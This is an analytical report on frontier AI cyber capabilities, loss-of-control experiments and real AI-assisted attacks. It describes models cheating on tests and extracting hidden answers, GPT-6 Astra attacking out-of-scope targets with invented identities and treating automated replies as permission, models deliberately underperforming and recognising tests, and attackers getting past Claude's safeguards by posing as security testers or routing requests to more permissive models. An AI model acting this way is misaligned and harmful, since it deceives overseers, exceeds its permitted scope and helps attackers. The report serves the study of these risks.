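Much of the public evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes its ranges as simulated networks in which experts have arranged computers, services and weaknesses into a chain of steps. In the range "The Last Ones", the attacker starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 computers and needs 32 steps to take over the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours.

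The model can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and AISI counts how many steps it completes. This count is a crude measure because the steps come in sequence, so a model that gets stuck at step 12 gets no credit for later steps it could have completed. AISI also can't tell from the count whether the model lacked the technical skill for that step or lost track of a long plan.

Real networks usually have security software that blocks or reports suspicious activity, and many have people who respond by disconnecting a machine or closing an account. The Last Ones has neither, and it doesn't penalise a model for setting off alerts, so a model can make a hundred easily detected mistakes and the only consequence is that it has fewer tokens left. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that an AI attacker took over two other training networks when nobody defended them. RAND's *AI agents put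 offensive cyber within reach of novices* therefore calls for tests with active defenders.

### From "The Last Ones" to "Zero Energy"

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

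With only ten attempts per checkpoint, luck could explain the difference between the two. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and 6 in 10 with about 26% to 88%. But the newer checkpoint also finished a second cyber range that the older one could not, which suggests a real improvement.

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a firm doing sensitive commercial research, and its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators and automated security software. AISI told the models to obtain an administrator's credential for the research part of the network. It did not plant a route to that goal or give them any hints. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released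 in 2026 would succeed.

On 1 December AISI announced that two models had beaten its hardened cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes out of twelve imply a true success rate of at least about 74%, which makes this result much firmer than the earlier ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Both models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

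The test's most serious weakness was a mistake in the network's set-up. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that it gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials. The result is therefore evidence of what the models can do once they are inside a network, but little evidence of whether they could get in. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, one Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches.

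The simulated network also had no security team monitoring it. Fifteen hours would give a good team plenty of time to notice an intruder, although the model may have spent much of that time on quiet analysis. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cybersecurity agency, says the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable team. However, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also says the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He considers it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations' networks on their own.

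### The cyber time horizon

AISI uses a different set of tests to measure how fast these abilities are improving. Each test is a self-contained task, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in one program. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's success rates to estimate its cyber time horizon, the length of task (in human time) that the model would complete 80% of the time. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

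In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 2.8 at the first rate and about 5.9 at the second. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not say whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

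Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes nearly five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the jump, because Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at cyber tasks at the time, but the best models had clearly moved well ahead of the trend.

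It is hard to say how far ahead Mythos Preview is. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, which is too short to show where the model would start to fail, and six long tasks are a small sample. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the budget on its ranges, because without that limit the models succeed too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. The February trend doesn't depend on any single model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out.

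### OpenAI's "Critical" level

OpenAI's capability thresholds for cybersecurity include High and, above it, Critical. A model can reach Critical in either of two ways, which OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out:

- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
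- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra was its first model to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why. Astra scored 100% on a test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did far better on the new test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also discovered unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

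This evidence mostly concerns the first condition, and a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI's decision therefore rested partly on judgement. The later Zero Energy runs are closer to the second condition. AISI thinks the models' behaviour in those runs supports OpenAI's rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

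Results were more mixed when the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested Astra on real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category. Irregular says that Astra did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, and the two companies may define it differently, which could explain the apparent contradiction with OpenAI's account.

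Irregular also ran a smaller set of 22 tasks, including some in evasion, which usually means avoiding detection. The two models scored almost the same on evasion, with Astra averaging 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, but Astra did better on the other two kinds of task. The sample is tiny, but if models are improving faster at breaking in than at hiding, results from ranges without defenders will exaggerate how much more dangerous each new model is. Organisations that monitor their networks well will then be safer than the headline results suggest.

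### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI could test Astra without its safeguards because OpenAI allowed it to. Anyone can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, so it matters how soon open-weight models catch up with Astra.

AISI tested two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and estimated that they were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. Through most of 2025, open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind. On 70 self-contained tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

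V4-Pro did worse on that range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading model even then. Its lag on sustained attacks was therefore longer than the headline estimate. AISI gives the range results less weight because it has so few ranges. It also says it may have slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to maximise their performance. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of about six months, but that comparison isn't specific to cyberattacks.

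The open models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could afford about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which would partly make up for a lower success rate.

Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. Astra was released in September 2026, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put the match between January and April. But AISI measured that lag against models from before Mythos Preview, and it warns that the figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that followed.

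### From an office network to the power or water supply

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, includes industrial control systems, so it is more relevant to essential services than The Last Ones. In April, Mythos Preview could not finish it. The model got stuck in the part made up of ordinary computers, so the result does not measure its skill with industrial equipment. The newer checkpoint finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, again with no defenders.

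Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consulting firm, went further and used real equipment. In an isolated laboratory, it built a mock factory with hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the firm gave two unnamed models the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no technical documents. A person had to approve every use of a weakness and every action with a physical effect.

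The models achieved all eight goals that Booz Allen had set. In one test they went from breaching the outer defences to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another they took control of the robotic arm and moved it. One model tried to replace the picture on the operators' screens but edited the wrong version. It detected that nothing had changed, identified the mistake and succeeded on the second try. It also found a single server with live connections to 14 industrial devices, from which an attacker could send commands to the machinery while showing the operators false readings.

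Firewalls and network separation slowed the models, and a local setting on one motor stopped them from starting it remotely, though they often found another route. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) points out that the models mostly used default passwords and the equipment's own commands, as a skilled engineer could have done. AI reduced the time needed for this work, which used to take several specialists days. Booz Allen, which sells cybersecurity services, has not named the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

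Planning an attack on a particular service seems to be harder. The security firm Frenos gave ten models information about simulated water, power and other industrial systems and asked for complete attack plans. The best three produced workable plans about 90% of the time, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. But Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka saldırı planlarında başarılı hale geldi* says they fully succeeded only 18% to 32% of the time. Some plans left out essential steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have.

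| Step towards an outage | Best evidence from simulations | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in from outside | Booz Allen's models breached the test plant's outer defences | AISI's ranges start from inside the network |
| Taking over the office network | Both Astra models, on every completed run of Zero Energy | A security team that responds |
| Reaching the control systems | 16 minutes at Booz Allen; 3 of 10 attempts on Cooling Tower | Live defenders; the variety of real plants |
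| Commanding equipment | A robotic arm and operators' screens at Booz Allen | Action without human approval |
| Cutting off power or water | Plans only | Any test of the effect on a working service |

The last step is different because an attacker can have access to a machine without knowing what will happen when it stops. Suppose an AI agent switches off a pump at a waterworks. If the storage tank is full, nobody loses water for hours. A second pump may start automatically, or an operator may restart the first by hand. To cut off the supply, the agent would have to know how much water the plant has stored, which equipment is on standby and what the staff can do manually. It also can't practise on the real plant without alerting people. *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (Help Net Security, 2026) quotes Kaspersky researchers who describe many recent attempts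 to tamper with industrial systems as "timid, lazy, or clumsy". In the few attacks that reach the machinery, the outcome depends on whether the attacker understands it well enough to break it.

AI could weaken this protection. An agent that controls the office network may find the plant's drawings and maintenance records there. Even without documents, one of Booz Allen's models recognised a device it had found as a safety-critical protective relay, which cuts the power when it senses a fault. Nobody has measured how much of a plant an agent could work out this way.

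An attacker who only wants disruption needs to know less about the plant. Yeniçağ notes that industrial systems are so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack can halt operations. In 2021, the owner of a major US fuel pipeline shut it down as a precaution after a cyberattack. The need to understand a plant therefore protects better against long, deliberate outages than against short, accidental ones.

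Researchers could run a more realistic test by letting an AI agent attack a working industrial system while people defend it. The Sans Institute, a cybersecurity training body, prepared such a system for NATO's Locked Shields exercise in 2026. It was a power generation system with close to 70 physical control devices, which 16 teams would defend against human attackers. Computer Weekly's *Sans Institute preps live systems for Nato cyber exercise* explains that participants would see turbines slow down and breakers open as a result of their decisions. A similar test with an AI agent could show whether it can get past the defenders and, if so, whether it can manipulate the turbines.

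## Experiments on whether AI agents stay under human direction

Tests on a cyber range show what an agent can break into when instructed to attack, but not whether it would attack without such instructions. To find out, researchers give an agent a task with rules and check whether it follows them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three conditions for loss of control, which concern a system's aims, abilities and environment, and these experiments bear on all three.

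### Aims: cheating to finish a task

Much of the evidence on agents' aims comes from tests designed to measure their abilities. In AISI's cyber tasks, a model has to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated environment. Each task has clear rules and an intended route to the answer, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked, three from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, had tried to cheat. AISI counts a model as cheating when it pursues the goal by breaking the rules or acting outside the task, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests, and the older GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. CAISI also found cheating when it searched the logs of its own agent tests. Some agents had come across the solution instead of working it out, and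 others had exploited the grading.

A model that breaks a rule may have made a mistake, or it may be misaligned. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the UN panel on how to tell the difference. Ordinary errors come from ignorance or bad luck, so they usually become rarer as a system gets more competent. A misaligned system's actions consistently work together towards something the user did not want, and greater competence can make the problem worse. By that standard, the cheating looks more like misalignment, since random mistakes would rarely lead a model to the answer.

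The aim in these cases is only to pass the test. CyberScoop quotes AISI's finding that models often did not reason about the cheating in their written chain of thought. That could mean the cheating is a habit learned in training rather than a plan to deceive, though such a habit is also harder to catch. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that when AISI asked the models whether they had cheated, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time.

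METR (2026) found in June that its estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at a 50% success rate changed enormously depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. The model exploited flaws in the test on several tasks, and in one case it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR scores attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
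|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The tasks take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, so a horizon of 270 hours extrapolates far past the longest task. If METR leaves out the cheating, it has no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The standard method probably underestimates the horizon, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

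METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of competing models and could not fully automate AI research. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

These rates depend partly on the test. METR thinks that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A ranking of models by honesty would also depend on whose tests were used. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but in AISI's tests GPT-5.4 cheated slightly more often than Sol.

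Besides cheating, AI systems can conceal their actions, change their behaviour when they detect a test and get round attempts to shut them down, according to evidence collected by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues.

### Ability: the skills needed for self-replication

A badly behaved system is fairly easy to stop while it runs only on its developer's computers, but it would be much harder to stop if it could copy itself to other machines and keep running there. AISI therefore tests models on the skills that self-replication would require. Success rates on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covered in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

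The 60% figure is not the chance that a model could escape. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to get and keep access to new computing resources. Weakness at a few steps can make the whole attempt fail. Suppose replication takes five independent steps and a model succeeds at each 60% of the time. It would complete all five about 8% of the time. If its success rate at one step were 10% instead, it would complete all five about 1.3% of the time.

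A 1.3% success rate per attempt is less reassuring if the system can keep trying, because a hundred independent attempts would have a 73% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts would not be independent, and people would have many chances to notice the failures. A frontier model also needs a lot of specialised hardware, so it could not simply run on the first office computer it reached.

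AISI had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the early signs of autonomy appeared only under tightly controlled experimental conditions. The tests therefore measure what a model can do when a researcher sets it the task, not whether it would attempt the task unprompted.

The figures also predate the models of 2026, which are far better at taking over computers. Help Net Security reported in December that both Astra models beat the Zero Energy range, so getting access to other people's machines may be less of an obstacle than it was. But the range only required the models to recover one credential, not to set up a working copy of themselves and keep it running. Its network also had no cloud services, though rented cloud computers are an obvious place for such a copy to run.

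METR wrote in June that, at least for the models of the time, limited ability was still a more important barrier to catastrophic loss of control than alignment was. It expects alignment to matter more as abilities improve. If METR is right, a system's failure to escape so far is mostly evidence about its skill, and that evidence will no longer apply once systems are more capable.

### Environment: the simulated supply-chain attack

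On 28 September 2026, AISI published an experiment that gave models a security task limited to certain systems, though other targets appeared to be within reach. It tested whether a model would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the real target relies on. Everything was simulated, including the responses to the model's commands, so no real system was at risk. The tests ran without the classifiers that normally block this activity.

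GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI ran fewer tests on it, so that result is less certain than the other two. In some runs Astra invented identities to deceive the simulated developers, and it used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews.

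AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that anything not on the list was out of scope. The attack rate fell substantially, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, though Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Vague instructions therefore explain much of the behaviour but not all of it. Even under the original instructions, Astra often acknowledged the task's limits in its reasoning before going past them.

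Astra also often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes Astra treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the reply. If a person had been there to answer, asking first might have prevented the attack. But many companies run agents so that nobody has to be there to answer, and asking for permission offers little protection if the agent will accept almost anything as a yes.

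OpenAI's own tests had more favourable results. OpenAI reports that in realistic browsing and workplace settings, Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions or getting round controls. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra produced roughly half as many serious warnings of misalignment.

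The two sets of results can both be correct. Most office tasks have an honest solution that a good model can find, so there is little reason to break a rule. In AISI's simulation, going out of bounds was a way to succeed. A model could become better behaved on average and still be more dangerous in the rare cases where following the rules would keep it from reaching its goal. OpenAI's average is more relevant to choosing an office assistant, and AISI's result to deciding how much access to give an agent with strong hacking skills.

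### Evaluation awareness

Another possible explanation for the difference is that Astra recognised some of the tests as tests, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This makes both good and bad results harder to interpret. A model that recognises a test may behave well only for the test, or it may attack freely because it treats the targets as imaginary, as a person does in a video game. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra results and does not claim to know whether it made them better or worse.

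A test environment can reveal more to an agent than its designers might expect. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

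The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more a test could understate how often it breaks the rules. For example, a model might break the rules in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20%, they will measure 8%, and if it recognises 90%, they will measure 1%, a tenth of the true rate.

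The evidence on recent models consists more of observations than of rates. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI found examples of Astra deliberately underperforming in an evaluation and reasoning about how testers were assessing it in ways that could undermine the assessment. These examples do not establish how often a model gives a misleading result, and a model may also respond to clues that it is being tested without writing anything about them.

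A model can also mistake the real world for a test. In July 2026, agents in AISI's cyber tests acted against real people on the live internet. AISI, as quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain to what extent the model recognised this. A model that behaves badly only in simulations is still dangerous if it can't reliably tell them from the real world.

METR finds GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI detected and reported it, which suggests that the company would also detect worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, in case they had learned to avoid detection. A reasonable objection is that, on this view, no test result would ever count as good news. METR answers that outside tests before release cannot establish whether such an improvement is real, and that evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal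 systems to check.

### Do staged scenarios invite the behaviour?

The main objection to these experiments is that the researchers set them up to produce bad behaviour. They choose a difficult task, remove the usual safeguards and leave a forbidden route open. Companies train models to finish tasks, so unsurprisingly some models take that route. On this view, the 29.2% result is specific to AISI's scenario and is weak evidence of what Astra would do at work.

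The objection is right that 29.2% is not the chance that Astra will attack somebody in ordinary use, where OpenAI's standard safeguards are meant to block such attacks. The attack rate also fell after AISI clarified its instructions, which shows how much the set-up matters.

The idea that the scenario invited attacks does less to explain why Astra completed more than four times as many as GPT-5.6 Sol, since the scenario should have invited attacks from both models. Part of the gap may be due to skill, because AISI's figure counts completed attacks and a weaker model could try and fail. But Astra would still be a bigger problem if it were equally willing to attack and more able to succeed. AISI also found that Astra carried out a range of other unsanctioned activities more often than the older models.

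Similar behaviour has also appeared in tests that nobody staged to produce it, which is the strongest reply to sceptics. According to AISI, the tests in July were an ordinary comparison of two cyber ranges, with seven models and 122 runs. Sceptics can still object that nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the open internet. OpenAI notes that AISI lists this as a possible contributing cause. But people often leave gaps in their instructions, so an agent that needs complete instructions to be safe is not safe enough to leave unsupervised with internet access.

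Better experiments could narrow the disagreement. Researchers could change one feature of a scenario at a time, such as the wording of the rules or the difficulty of the honest route, and report attempt and success rates separately. Basing scenarios on real incidents would also make them harder to dismiss as contrived. AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable in its Astra tests and thinks the method could work on a much larger scale. This method would still miss kinds of failure that have not happened yet, and AISI calls finding those "an urgent and open technical question".

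## Attacks on essential services and misuse of AI by people

Hackers have cut off electricity, fuel and medical payments without help from AI. Most of these services came back within days or weeks, and the reasons they recovered in that time suggest what an attacker would need in order to do lasting harm.

| Attack | What it disrupted | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian power companies, December 2015 | Electricity for about 225,000 customers | Up to six hours |
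| Kyiv substation, December 2016 | About a fifth of the city's electricity | About an hour |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | Computers at shipping, drug and other companies worldwide | Days to months, depending on the company |
| Colonial Pipeline, May 2021 | A pipeline carrying nearly half of the US East Coast's fuel | About five days |
| Change Healthcare, February 2024 | Medical claims and payments across the United States | Weeks for many services, about nine months for full recovery of the main claims network |

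In 2015 the attackers spent months inside the networks of three regional power companies. They then opened circuit breakers at about 30 substations, wiped computers and disabled the equipment that let operators control the breakers remotely. Staff restored power by driving to the substations and closing the breakers by hand, but the companies had to run parts of the grid manually for months.

The 2016 attack could have been much worse. The security researcher Joe Slowik later concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays. Without them, switching the power back on might have damaged equipment that takes months to replace. That part of the attack failed, partly because of a programming mistake. An AI system that tests and corrects its own code might have avoided that mistake.

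NotPetya was malicious software that spread through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. It looked like ransomware, which encrypts files until the victim pays, but paying did not bring the files back. The White House estimated the damage at more than $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk rebuilt about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. It was lucky that a power cut in Ghana had disconnected a server there, which preserved the only surviving copy of the data that controlled access to its network.

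Colonial shut its pipeline as a precaution after ransomware hit its business computers. The pipeline was undamaged, so it could restart within days. Change Healthcare took far longer to recover, although the attackers damaged no equipment there either. It handled about 15 billion transactions a year, and many hospitals and pharmacies had no other way to get paid. Its parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom and lent care providers billions of dollars to keep them operating.

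How long these disruptions lasted therefore depended heavily on whether people had a substitute, such as a hand-operated breaker or a spare copy of the data. To make the damage last, attackers would have had to destroy equipment that is slow to replace, ruin the backups, or keep attacking many places at once so that no region could help another.

### Two biological attacks

The best-known biological attacks by non-state groups or individuals failed or stayed small for different reasons. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and the head of its biological programme had done graduate research in virology. It tried several times in the early 1990s to spread disease in and around Tokyo, but nobody is known to have died. The anthrax it released in 1993 was a vaccine strain that is harmless to people, and the cult also had trouble producing and releasing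 biological agents. In 1995 it killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway with sarin, a chemical weapon.

A knowledgeable adviser could have warned Aum that it had the wrong strain, but the cult would still have had to obtain a different strain and solve its other problems.

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence scientist who had worked with anthrax for decades. He died before he could stand trial, and a scientific panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the skill, material and laboratory that novices lack.

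Anthrax rarely passes from person to person, so neither attack could have become a pandemic. The longest disruption from the 2001 attack came from the clean-up, which kept a main Washington mail centre closed for over two years.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign in which hackers used Claude to do most of the work. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

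People chose the targets and built the software that coordinated many copies of Claude. Claude then mapped each network, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. A person had to approve the main steps, such as moving from looking around to breaking in. To get past Claude's training, the hackers told it they worked for security firms that were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

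Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the hacking campaign. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. Those times don't include building the coordinating software. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that this was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. He thinks the campaign would otherwise have needed a team of about ten.

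Claude's hacking was also unreliable. Its results sometimes included passwords that did not work, or public information presented as a discovery, so the operators had to check them.

Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was a turning point. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group asks why models that frustrate everyone else would do so much of what attackers ask. The article also questions the value of automation when so few of the attacks succeeded. But a low success rate matters less when attempts take little effort. If AI lets an operator make ten times as many attempts but the success rate falls to a fifth of its previous level, the operator still breaks into twice as many organisations.

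The lack of evidence is a better objection. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could use to check its account or find the hackers. Klein told CyberScoop that the company had shared these privately. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the campaign but said that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to step in. The 80 to 90% figure measures AI's share of the work, and judging how much more dangerous AI made the group would require a comparison with ordinary hacking tools.

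### AI in attacks on essential services

The clearest publicly documented case from 2026 is an attack on the water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico, which was part of a larger campaign against Mexican government bodies. The security firm Gambit Security recovered the attacker's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, to help. The two firms had more than 350 files, mostly AI-written scripts, so the evidence does not depend on an AI company's account.

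Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the unknown attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that linked the office network to the industrial systems, recognised its importance and looked for a way in. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026) notes that nobody had explicitly asked Claude to find such systems. It read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the control systems.

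The attacker had shown no real knowledge of industrial equipment, so Claude supplied knowledge they probably lacked. It also cut days or weeks of programming to hours. But its methods were familiar, and a password stopped it. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

Other 2026 cases involve extortion. The security firm Sysdig described an AI agent that broke into an organisation, took over a database and encrypted it, after a person chose the victim and supplied the first password. According to ITPro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'*, the agent fixed a failed login in 31 seconds. It also encrypted the data in a way that the victim could not reverse, even by paying. NotPetya's victims could not recover their data by paying either, but here the cause may have been a mistake by the agent. A criminal who wants only money could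 therefore cause lasting damage by accident if the victim has no backup.

It is often hard to establish whether attackers used AI. Ransomware encrypted 37 machines at a group of British schools in September 2026, and the security firm Bitdefender inferred from the timing of the commands that an AI model had written some of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (2026) explains that the attacker replaced a whole command as quickly as they had made tiny corrections. The inference is reasonable, but a person with prepared commands could produce a similar pattern, so this evidence is much weaker than the evidence from Monterrey.

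Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how widely these methods have spread. A French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, including European political parties and media, and got into at least 14. Suspected Russian spies had AI agents check whether security products detected their malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters group stole millions of payment card records from a technology provider. At an energy company, they claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

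The activist's success rate looks better than GTG-1002's, but the targets were different, and a small political party is probably easier to hack than a large technology company. Anthropic says none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. AI mainly reduced the effort needed for familiar attacks, which makes more organisations worth attacking, possibly including small water utilities and rural hospitals.

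### Chikungunya and the other biology cases

Anthropic's September report also covers five cases in biology. The best known began in May 2026, when an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system, though it could also have contributed to better vaccines. Anthropic was more suspicious than usual because the application presented the researchers as civilians but placed the work at a military institute.

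The request came through a platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The operator then changed the platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator had presented as a fix for excessive refusals. Claude also helped to edit later documents from the chikungunya project, which emphasised how the project's changes to the virus weakened it.

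The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the company withheld the researchers' names partly because it was unsure of their aims. The word "blocked" fits only some of what happened:

- A researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude. The filters on stronger models confined the work to Anthropic's weakest ones, and the company thinks they gave mostly clerical help.
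- Someone used Claude Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The filter let it through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- Two projects on toxins went ahead largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed the filter to keep novices from making known weapons, and these were experts studying new compounds that could become medicines or poisons.

Anthropic says that researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. For example, most of the thousands of scientists in Biopreparat, the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme, thought they were doing basic or defensive research.

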